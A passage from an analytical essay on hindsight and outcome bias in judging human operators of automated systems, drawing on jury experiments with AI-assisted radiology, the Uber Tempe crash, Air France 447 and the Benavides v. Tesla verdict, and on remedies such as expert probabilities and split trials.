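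The money is lost in every version, and nobody rated a user who gave the same instruction and made an honest profit. Hindsight could therefore account for much or very little of the 42 points for foreseeability.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) comes closer to varying the outcome. Its three studies, with 1,153 participants, examined how people respond to harmful decisions by AI systems. People blamed the system's users more when a decision seemed more harmful, but this made little or no difference to how much they blamed the system. If accidents follow the same pattern, a death would increase the blame on Joel but not on the software. But a more harmful decision can also be a worse decision, whereas the software's drift was equally bad driving whether or not the man was on the hard shoulder.

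### An alarm on the record

An accident can look more foreseeable in hindsight if the supervisor overruled a warning from the machine. Radiologists, for example, now often read scans with software that flags possible abnormalities, and can overrule it. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep permanent records of the AI's findings on the images. If a patient turns out to have had a bleed in the brain, a reviewer can see that the software flagged it and which radiologist dismissed the alarm. The alarm makes the harm look foreseeable, but the patient's file omits the false alarms that the same software gave about other patients that week.

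In an experiment published in 2025, radiology researcher Michael Bernstein and his colleagues tested how an AI's findings affect jurors' judgments of a radiologist. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in a suit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer in the chest. The radiologist had used no AI, an AI that also missed the abnormality, or an AI that found it. The jurors decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care owed to the patient.

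Some participants also learned the software's error rate. If the software had found the abnormality, they read that its false discovery rate was 50 percent, meaning half of its alarms were wrong. If it had missed the abnormality, they read that its false omission rate was 1 percent, meaning one in 100 of its all-clear results was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the patient or the patient's family.

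| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% false omission rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% false discovery rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors were about 17 percentage points more likely to find against the radiologist in the bleed case, and about 13 points in the cancer case, when the radiologist had overruled an alarm. Evidence that the machine had made the same mistake as the radiologist did not significantly help the defence unless jurors also heard how rarely the machine made such mistakes.

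Disclosing the error rates clearly helped the radiologist in the bleed case. In the cancer case, the reductions were only 6 and 7 points. Assuming an even split, each group had about 136 people, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

Bernstein and his colleagues varied the warning but kept the outcome fixed: every radiologist missed a real abnormality, and every patient was harmed. The 17-point difference therefore doesn't measure hindsight bias. It may also be justified, because the radiologist had the alarm before making the decision, which makes it ex ante evidence, and overruling a good alarm can be careless. How careless depends on how often the alarm is right, and jurors who didn't know this had to guess. Bernstein suspects that many of them think of AI as "magic". The jurors also knew that the alarm was right on this occasion, which made a high guess more likely.

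### What an alarm is worth beforehand

A hypothetical example shows how wrong such a guess can be. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the software flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the clear scans.

| | Scans | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 10 | 9 |
| No bleed | 990 | about 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 59 |

Only 9 of the 59 flags are correct, so a flag means about a 15 percent chance of a bleed, and the false discovery rate is about 85 percent. A juror who has heard that the software catches 90 percent of bleeds may think that a flag makes a bleed 90 percent likely. Many of the federal judges who considered the loose barrel seem to have made the same mistake. For the juror, the known outcome also appears to confirm the mistaken estimate.

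The radiologist then looks at the 59 flagged scans. Suppose she sees eight of the nine bleeds and correctly clears 49 of the 50 false alarms. She has overruled the software 50 times and was right 49 times, so the chance of a bleed in a patient whose scan she cleared was 2 percent. But the 49 patients she was right about have no reason to sue, and the jury will hear only about the bleed she missed, which the software had flagged correctly.

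She could still be negligent even if the chance of a missed bleed was 2 percent. By Hand's inequality, if a missed bleed does $1 million of harm, a 2 percent chance of one justifies up to $20,000 of precautions. A colleague's second opinion on the scan might cost $200. She should have asked for one if the colleague would probably have seen the bleed and the delay would not have harmed a patient who might need urgent stroke treatment. An accurate base rate gives jurors the right value of *P*, which can count against a defendant as well as for one.

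This casts some doubt on how jurors used the error rates in Bernstein's experiment. A false discovery rate of 50 percent is much better than the 85 percent in the invented example. Before the radiologist looks at it, a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a bleed. A radiologist who overrules such a flag therefore has more reason to suspect a bleed than one working without AI. But jurors who learned the rate seem to have treated the flag as no warning. They found against the radiologist slightly less often (48.8 percent) than jurors who read of no AI (56.3 percent), though the difference was not statistically significant.

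According to AuntMinnie, the researchers think that evidence of the AI's errors makes jurors more forgiving of human ones. That would explain why the error rate helped the radiologist whether the software had found the bleed or missed it. It would also mean that jurors became more sympathetic without necessarily judging the risk better. When the software had missed the bleed, jurors may also have had a good reason to be lenient, because a bleed missed by a system with few wrong all-clears was probably hard to see.

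### Reading the scan twice

In a follow-up published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the same team varied what the radiologist did. The 282 participants read about a case in which the AI correctly flags a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concludes that there is no bleed (Penn State, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). The patient, a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke, then gets a blood thinner that worsens the bleeding and causes permanent brain damage (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

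In one version, the radiologist reads the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist reads it first without the AI and then again with the flag. The radiologist's conclusion is the same each time. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an earlier version of the study, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7 percent) sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) after two. A rough calculation from those counts suggests that the true gap is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

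The result for a single reading is close to the 72.9 percent in the earlier experiment, which suggests that the penalty for overruling a correct alarm is real, at least for this story. With two readings, the figure is about the same as for a radiologist who had no AI.

Jurors had some reason to prefer the radiologist who read the scan twice. A second reading is extra care, and an opinion formed before seeing the flag is independent of it. AJMC reports that participants were told to apply the level of care radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances. To do that well, they would need to know how often ordinary radiologists read a flagged scan twice and how often they overrule a flag. Dekker asks for the same kind of comparison with ordinary practice when investigators find that a pilot broke a rule. Without that information, jurors have little to go on except the flag and the patient's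 brain damage.

Neither experiment includes a patient whose flagged scan was actually clear. A radiologist who overrules that flag after one reading has taken the same care as one who does so and misses a bleed. Comparing verdicts on the two would show how much of the 74.7 percent depends on the bleed. In practice people rarely make this comparison, for the same reason that nobody asks about Mara.

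The penalty could also change what supervisors do. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports experiments by Kevin Tobia and colleagues in which potential jurors were surprisingly favourable to doctors' use of AI in precision medicine. Woods and colleagues described operators who are blamed whether they accept a machine's bad advice or reject its good advice. These experiments suggest that rejecting good advice is the greater risk for the operator, and deferring to the machine would expose patients to further tests and worry. In the invented example, a radiologist who stopped overruling flags would send 50 more patients for further tests, 49 of them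 needlessly, to catch the one bleed she would have missed.

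## What real investigations and verdicts show

Participants in those experiments judged a short, invented case within minutes, whereas real investigators and courts can spend years examining recorder data, phone records and witness accounts. For three fatal accidents, there is enough public evidence to separate what the operator could observe at the time, what investigators learned later, and the basis for the finding of fault.

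### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline based on the car's data and a camera that faced Vasquez.

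| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
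| 1.2 | Predicts a collision; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of where the object had been, so it could not detect that Herzberg was walking across the road. Uber had added the one-second pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The car gave the operator no warning during the pause. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, and by then it was too late for that. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In a simulation Volvo ran after the crash, its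 system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements.

Vasquez could not see any of this happening inside the software, but the NTSB found that nothing blocked her view of Herzberg and that streetlights lit the crossing well enough. An attentive driver might have missed Herzberg at first because the car was still coming out of a curve. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, and a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. Vasquez looked up about a second too late to do that.

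The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The word "likely" is appropriate because Uber expected operators to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified something. An operator who saw Herzberg would have had to decide within two to four seconds whether the car was about to slow down by itself.

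The evidence that Vasquez was not attentive is strong. Her account streamed a television talent show throughout the 39 minutes the car spent on public roads. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She told investigators that the phone was in her purse and that she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction near the time of the crash. Her lawyers later claimed that she had been looking at Uber's staff messaging app while the show was playing, according to Fox News. Checking work messages would be a better reason to look down than watching the show, but neither would justify looking away for so much of the trip.

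### Two police assessments

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said that Uber was probably not at fault (Jenkins, 2018, *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault*). She said the collision would have been difficult to avoid "in any kind of mode" because Herzberg came "from the shadows right into the roadway" (quoted more fully in Phoenix New Times). Three months later, her department called the crash "entirely avoidable" in its report (Claims Journal, 2018) and concluded that it would not have happened if Vasquez had been monitoring the road (KTAR).

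Learning about the death cannot explain why the police changed their assessment, because they knew of it both times. They had also gathered new evidence by the second assessment. A search warrant produced the streaming records, and KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018) reports that police counted more than 200 downward glances in 22 minutes. Moir had relied on video from the car, in which Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators who visited the road at night found visibility considerably better than the video suggested. The early account also had the wrong speed limit. TribLive reported 35 miles an hour, but the limit was 45. TribLive also reported that Moir had not ruled out charges against the person behind the wheel, so her first assessment was more favourable to Uber than to Vasquez.

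The change therefore mostly reflects new evidence, though hindsight may have made the second assessment too confident. Four nights after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague in dark clothes holding a bicycle, and saw her from 637 feet away. But the officer was driving at 5 miles an hour and presumably expected to find someone there. In Dekker's terms, the test shows that a pedestrian was available to be seen at that distance, but not that a driver at normal speed would have noticed her. It supports the NTSB's "likely" more than the police's "entirely avoidable".

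The dark video is enough to explain the mistake in Moir's first assessment. Hindsight could also have contributed, since people who know about an accident can come to see it as inevitable.

### The safety board's findings and the guilty plea

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. As in the Asiana 214 investigation, the NTSB treated the operator's lapse as the probable cause and the organisation's failings as contributing factors.

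Much of the case against Uber rests on facts the company had before the crash. Uber trained operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators reported meeting them, but it did not design its software to account for them. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. When Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original impact. This result shows how to prevent such a crash, but it does not show what Uber should have known in March 2018.

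Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, went further in a separate statement, which is the part of the NTSB's report that looks most like hindsight bias. He called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and wrote that the sequence of events was predictable "except for the exact time and place". He had good grounds to say that people monitor reliable machines badly and that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks at night. But the sequence in Tempe also included repeated misclassification and a pause in braking when it was most needed, and he cited nobody who had predicted that combination.

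The NTSB also called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which may explain why looking away felt safe. Her familiarity with the route doesn't explain as well why she started a television show just before the car went onto public roads, where her main task was to keep watch. The NTSB described one of her long looks down as deliberate.

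In March 2019, county prosecutor Sheila Polk found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. According to Fortune (2019), she recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". An expert on vision can estimate what a driver would have seen, but what a driver should have seen also depends on how much care the law requires.

No jury answered either question. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in her situation. That would be a serious question if she had been watching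 and reacted slowly, but she was looking down until about a second before impact.

Finding the operator careless does not require hindsight. Under Hand's inequality, even a small risk of killing someone is enough to make her careless, because not watching a show at work is almost no burden. Hindsight would matter more in comparing her fault with Uber's, because Uber's options each had real drawbacks. For example, braking for every suspected hazard could have caused other crashes.

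### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic at night on the way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people aboard. The pilots were trying to fly the aircraft rather than neglecting it. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012, after search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

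Ice crystals had blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became unreliable for about a minute, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The captain was resting, so one of the two co-pilots had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet. He raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. In a stall, air no longer flows smoothly enough over the wings to hold the aircraft up. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot mostly kept it raised, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

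A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. It stopped while the aircraft was still stalled because the measured speed had fallen so low that the system treated the data it used as invalid. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right action, the data became valid again and the warning came back. Raising the nose would then have silenced it, even though that was the wrong action.

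The pilots could see that they were losing height and hear the warning, but they had no display of the angle at which air was meeting the wings, which would have shown the stall directly. An investigator with the recorder data can plot that angle for the whole fall and may find the stall obvious.

The BEA concluded that the crew of flight 447 never recognised the stall. It cited surprise and a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. It also considered that the flight director, which at times displayed nose-up commands, may have misled the co-pilot, and that he may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. The evidence about his beliefs is weaker than the evidence about training, because nobody survived and investigators could not interview him as they could the Asiana pilots.

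The criminal case was against the companies, Airbus and Air France. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, but it later went to trial, and in April 2023 a court cleared both of involuntary manslaughter. It found them imprudent but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Airbus (2026) said it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and noted that the judgment went against the public prosecutor's submissions.

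Both courts knew that 228 people had died, so knowledge of the outcome cannot by itself explain why they disagreed. The lower court found imprudence but doubted causation, which depends on whether the crew would have recovered if the companies had acted differently. Hindsight could affect that judgment, because a crash that seems inevitable in retrospect is easier to trace to a single cause. But the verdicts alone don't show whether either court was biased.

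Airways, an aviation magazine, reports that the appeal court called the accident a "foretold catastrophe" that the companies could have prevented by dealing sooner with known risks, including pitot icing and inadequate training. If those risks were known before the accident, they are fair evidence for judging the companies. But other crews had lost their speed readings to ice and landed safely. The companies should have learned from those flights that the readings could fail again, but they might also have concluded that crews could cope. How strongly the earlier flights pointed to a fatal stall depends on how often crews lost their readings and how close those flights came to disaster.

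Under the reported wording, the pilots bear no responsibility, even though the co-pilot's inputs caused the stall. A human-factors researcher could accept this if better training would have prevented those inputs. But "solely" is harder to defend as a statement about causes, because the crew's actions contributed to the accident even if nobody blames them.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The driver in this case did almost what Joel did. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in the Florida Keys using Autopilot, the company's partial automation. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes how he dropped his phone and, while looking for it on the floor, ran a stop sign at 65 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon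 Angulo.

McGee could have seen the end of the road if he had looked up, but he had no way of knowing whether the software had registered the obstacle. "I trusted the technology too much," he testified, according to IEN's *Jury Orders Tesla to Pay More than $240 Million*. He said he had believed the car would warn him and brake if it detected something in front of it. The testimony explains his conduct, but he gave it years after the crash, when he had good reasons to remember trusting the car.

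The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and had not disengaged it when they showed signs of distraction. SAN's *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash* reports that Tesla replied that McGee was "solely at fault". Tesla also argued that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

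On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla said it planned to appeal.

Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, reports that the judge told jurors deciding on punitive damages to consider what Tesla knew of the danger and how serious its misconduct was. Tesla's knowledge before the crash is proper evidence of fault. A juror would be less justified in inferring that knowledge from the crash itself, unless Tesla was in a position to learn of the danger and had not disclosed everything it knew, as in Sanchirico's microwave example.

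It is unclear from the percentages how the jury reached them. Jurors may have thought McGee was twice as careless as Tesla, or that his conduct contributed twice as much to the crash. They were also judging a driver who was speeding and missed a stop sign, which would have been careless in any car. Joel's three-second glance on a motorway is less clearly careless, and a jury might divide the fault differently.

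### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest to an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

A case fits the idea only if the operator was blamed more than their control over events would justify.

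| Case | What the operator could have done | Finding on the operator | Finding on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Probably avoided or softened the crash by watching the road | Probable cause; guilty plea | Contributing factor; no charge |
| Flight 447 | Recovered by lowering the nose, if the crew had recognised the stall | No criminal finding; the pilots died | Convicted on appeal in 2026 |
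| Benavides | Looked up and braked | 67% of the fault | 33% of the fault; $243 million to pay |

The Tempe case fits the metaphor best in its legal result. Vasquez was punished for the crash and her employer, Uber, was not, even though its decisions contributed. But she had more control than the metaphor suggests, and the NTSB published a long account of Uber's failings, so blaming her did not keep the company's part out of the record.

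Elish used Flight 447 as an example of operators taking the blame, but an appeal court has now placed all the responsibility on the manufacturer and the airline, although that judgment is not final. The criminal case is an imperfect test of her argument because a court cannot convict dead pilots. To see whether people blamed the crew unfairly, one would have to study the years of public and professional argument before the trial.

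The verdict in *Benavides* assigned 67 percent of the fault to the driver, McGee, but most of the damages to the company. According to Marquette University Law School, most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. If McGee had been the victim and his family had sued, they would have received nothing in most states, which bar claims by people who were mainly at fault. The metaphor may therefore describe the typical case better than this one, though a driver assigned 67 percent of the fault has not necessarily been blamed too much.

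Neither driving case involves an operator who was watching and still could not prevent the crash. Beckers and colleagues found that people blamed even an attentive driver, which is a stronger sign of a moral crumple zone than blame for an inattentive one. A real verdict against an attentive driver who could not prevent the crash would test Elish's idea better than Vasquez or McGee.

*Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article by researchers on human-automation interaction, gives a reason to look beyond the driver in cases like these. It cites research going back to the 1950s that people cannot monitor a machine for long periods, and argues that partial automation requires drivers to do just that. It says a designer may be legally liable for omitting a precaution if scientists already knew of a systematic link between that omission and the kind of accident that followed. This argument relies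 on knowledge from before the crash, so hindsight does not undermine it. It shows that some drivers will stop watching, but not how many crashes a particular alarm or camera would have prevented. It also does not excuse every driver, because losing concentration after an hour is different from choosing to watch a show.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Unsafe at any AUC* that investigators generally assume operators acted in good faith and made the best judgments they could with the information they had. They also warn that some approaches to AI safety shift responsibility onto front-line developers and users. Good faith is a sensible starting assumption and fits the pilots of flight 447, but the streaming records in the Tempe case count against it.

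### Why one case cannot prove bias

Measuring an outcome effect requires comparing a judgment made after a bad outcome with a judgment of the same conduct made after a better one. A real case provides only the first. If Herzberg had crossed ten seconds later, the NTSB would have had no crash to investigate, so nobody knows what it would have written about Vasquez. A harsh finding may reflect bias or bad conduct, and readers can't tell which from the finding alone.

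The Tempe record contains two partial comparisons. On her first loop of the route, about 23 minutes before the crash, Vasquez looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same section of road without incident. That was about five times as long as her last look down before the impact, but it appears in an official report only because the crash was investigated. The NTSB found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed recordings of her before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

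Vasquez can also be compared with her colleagues. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained nine, and the NTSB mentions no prosecution of any of them. Vasquez ended up with a criminal record, but this difference does not measure bias, because a charge of negligent homicide requires a death and an employer has different aims from a prosecutor. The record also does not show how long the 18 had looked away or what they were doing, so some may have been far less careless than she was.

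The way the evidence was collected also weakens these comparisons. Investigators measured Vasquez's gaze second by second because she had crashed. Uber said it usually checked recordings only after someone reported a possible violation, so nobody knows how much time its operators typically spent looking down. If investigators had found similar behaviour on half of the uneventful trips, the main failure would seem to be Uber's supervision, but if they had found it on one trip in a hundred, Vasquez would look much worse than her colleagues.

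The same problem affects claims that a company ignored warnings. Kroll and colleagues write that a closer look at disasters shows people knew of the risks beforehand but did not act on them. This may be true of every disaster they discuss, but organisations also leave known risks alone in many cases where no disaster follows, and a study that starts from disasters leaves those cases out. Without them, nobody can tell how well a neglected warning predicts an accident, or whether a careful manager would have picked out that warning from the others.

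Case records are better suited to checking the reasons behind a finding. Uber's decision to use one operator per car was on record before the crash, so a critic can judge it by what the company knew then. The claim that the whole sequence was predictable needs support from a prediction made before the crash. If a finding relies on something nobody could have known at the time, a reader can identify the mistake without a matched case. This doesn't show that hindsight caused the mistake, since investigators can make the same mistake for other reasons.

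## What reduces the distortion

Experience does not reliably stop people's judgments from changing once they know the outcome, so researchers have tested other remedies. These include steadying people's probability estimates, warning them about hindsight bias, withholding part of the outcome and rewriting accident reports. Review by experts who do not know the outcome and standards written before an accident are still mostly proposals.

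### Giving people a probability

Kneer and Skoczeń tested three remedies using the story of Ms Russel's flooded lodgings. In one experiment, 175 people estimated the chance of a flood before they learned how the season ended. In another, some of the 321 participants read two possible endings, with and without a flood, before learning which had happened. In the third, 169 people read that the case had gone to court, where an expert witness put the chance of a flood that year at 5 percent.

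The table shows how much harsher people's answers were after a flood than after a dry season, as Cohen's *d*.

| Judgment | No remedy | Own estimate first | Both endings | Expert's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective probability | 0.66 | 0.57 | Not significant | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Subjective probability | 0.78 | 0.49 | Not significant | 0.25 (not significant) |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.46 | Not significant | 0.28 (not significant) |
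| Blame | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Making an estimate first helped least. This is understandable because an estimate based on a short story is only a guess, which people feel free to revise. Courts could hardly use this remedy, since jurors usually know that someone was hurt before they hear any evidence. An organisation can use it more easily, as Joel's employer did when the fleet manager put her 5 percent estimate in a memo.

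Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the expert's probability estimate worked best, and their earlier results suggest why. The flood made people judge Ms Russel more negligent mainly by making a flood seem more likely. A stated probability prevents that shift, whereas the other remedies leave people to work out the probability themselves. The deaths also affected blame and punishment directly, which a stated probability does not prevent, and some of that effect remained.

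The evidence that the expert's figure works better than reading both endings is weaker than the evidence that it works better than making an estimate first. When Kneer and Skoczeń pooled the farmer's story with the speeding driver's, reading both endings reduced the effect on probability, negligence, blame and punishment about as reliably as the expert's figure did. Only the expert's figure significantly reduced the effect on recklessness. In the driver's story, the effect on punishment was smaller when participants read both endings (*d* = 0.91) than when they were given the expert's figure (*d* = 1.12).

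Both groups can still be wrong after the gap between them closes. More than half the participants who read the expert's figure still put the objective chance of a flood above 5 percent. Some may have set the answer slider carelessly, and others may have doubted the expert.

A juror can reasonably doubt the expert, and the outcome then affects the juror's estimate of the risk. Suppose a juror is 90 percent sure that the expert's 5 percent is right, and thinks the chance of a flood was 50 percent if the expert is wrong. Before learning the outcome, the juror should put the chance at 9.5 percent. That estimate should fall to about 7.5 percent after a dry season and rise to about 29 percent after a flood. The remedy therefore depends on a figure that people have good reason to trust.

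Kneer and Skoczeń warn that courts need to choose the experts who estimate the danger carefully, because the estimate has so much influence. In the United States and Britain the opposing parties choose these experts, while in much of continental Europe the judge can. An expert who makes the estimate after the accident may also be biased by knowing the outcome. A frequency counted from earlier records is less open to this bias, such as the rate of strong crosswinds that Abbott and Bramble calculated from ordinary flights. Even with a sound estimate of the danger, a court still has to ask whether the operator could have known it.

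### Warning jurors about hindsight

Judges can easily warn jurors about hindsight bias, but the warnings do not work consistently. The warning in the 1995 drawbridge study had no detectable effect. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, describes several later attempts. Peter Clarkson and colleagues tested two warnings in a case against an auditor. The short one, which defined hindsight bias and mentioned that it affects jurors, made no difference. The longer one reduced the bias. It also included examples of what the auditor could not have known, such as a deepening recession, and a statement that using such information was unfair. In a patent case, Gregory Mandel told people to avoid hindsight when deciding whether an invention had been obvious, but this did not work.

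Conklin suspected that such warnings come too late, and tested one given before the facts. Each of 132 people read one of two stories. In one, a student with a fake gun plays a prank on his roommate, whose elderly grandfather has a heart attack. In the other, supporters of a law kill two congressmen the day after a heated rally. Half first read a warning that people overestimate the likelihood of events they know happened, with an instruction to try to view the facts like someone who doesn't know the outcome. Those who read the warning put the likelihood of injury at 41.9 percent on average, compared with 56.0 percent for those who didn't.

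The difference is probably real, but it doesn't show that timing caused it, because nobody in the experiment read the same warning after the facts.

Conklin also had no group that judged the prank or the rally without knowing how it ended, so nobody can tell whether 41.9 percent is close to what people would have said beforehand. The warning told participants which way they were likely to err, so some may have just lowered their answers. A warning about eyewitnesses had a similar problem, according to *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*. It made jurors rely less on weak identifications without making them better at telling weak from strong. A hindsight warning that lowered every estimate would help a careless operator as much as a careful one.

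The results are probably mixed partly because some warnings give reasons and others only give an order. Diamond and Casper, in *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, found that jurors in a price-fixing case were more likely to follow instructions that came with explanations. Clarkson's two warnings fit this pattern, and so does Mandel's bare instruction. Simply telling jurors to ignore information rarely works, as Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) note in their study of inadmissible evidence, and it can even draw attention to that information.

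The studies also measured different things. Conklin asked for a likelihood, while Kamin and Rachlinski counted findings of liability. An average estimate can fall by 14 points without changing many verdicts. Large effects would be surprising anyway, because a meta-analysis of 150 results, cited in the New Jersey study, found an average correlation of only 0.07 between giving jurors an instruction and their behaviour.

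A remedy that helps one group may not help another. *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions*, by Anderson, Jennings and colleagues, tested two methods on judges. Conklin reports that having the judges consider alternative outcomes made no difference, but mock jurors in a similar case showed less bias after ranking how likely the alternatives were. Zenker, Baath and Sarwar (2016) asked Swedish judges to give reasons for and against their view of a witness who had a criminal record. This slightly reduced bias among 239 professional judges but increased it among 372 lay judges. Although the study concerned a different bias, its results are a reason to test a remedy on the people who will use it.

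A defendant might instead call a psychologist to explain hindsight bias to the jury. Temple Law's *I'm Not an Eye Doctor, But I'm Here to Help You* reports that courts are reluctant to allow experts only to give this warning. One court reasoned, in effect, that anyone who knows the saying about 20/20 hindsight already understands the problem. But knowing the saying is unlikely to be enough to prevent the bias, since Fischhoff's students did no better when he asked them to ignore what they knew about the outcome.

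### Splitting the trial

A court can also keep part of the outcome from the jury by splitting the trial. Jurors first hear how the defendant behaved and decide whether the defendant is liable. They hear how badly the plaintiff was hurt, and set the damages, only if they find liability. *Bifurcation Unbound* (Gensler, 2000) explains that American federal courts can already do this under Rule 42(b) of their procedural rules. Courts often split trials for a simpler reason, because a verdict for the defendant makes the damages phase unnecessary.

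Matt Groebe, a psychologist writing in The Jury Expert, tested split trials with written versions of the drawbridge case. At a hearing before any flood, 41 percent of participants wanted the city to be required to employ an operator. In an ordinary trial, 95 percent found the city liable for not having one. In a split trial, where jurors knew there had been a flood but not how much damage it did, 54 percent found the city liable.

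Groebe concludes that splitting the trial essentially eliminated hindsight bias, because the difference between 54 and 41 percent was not statistically significant. The results support the more modest claim that splitting the trial removed about three quarters of the gap. The remaining 13-point gap could be real even though the experiment could not confirm it. The 95 percent is also far above the 57.7 percent in the original drawbridge study, so the size of the benefit may depend heavily on how an experimenter describes the events.

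It is also doubtful that the split trial worked by removing hindsight bias. The three groups' verdicts differed significantly, but their estimates of the chance of a preventable flood did not. That looks more like outcome bias, with the extent of the damage changing the verdict directly. In a second experiment, Groebe had mock jurors in a split trial imagine either the most likely damage to the bakery or the most severe. Of those who imagined likely damage, 52 percent found the city liable, compared with 76 percent of those who imagined severe damage. He advises defence lawyers to encourage jurors to picture mild harm, and plaintiffs' lawyers to do the opposite. Skilled lawyers could therefore undo much of the benefit of splitting the trial.

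The main practical obstacle is that a trial usually reveals that harm occurred. Jurors in a flood case, for example, know that nobody would have sued without a flood. Conklin adds that an injured plaintiff may have to testify in the first stage and may arrive in a wheelchair, and that some witnesses would have to appear twice. At Joel's trial, the dead man's family would be suing. In a prosecution for causing a death, the jury would learn of the death from the charge.

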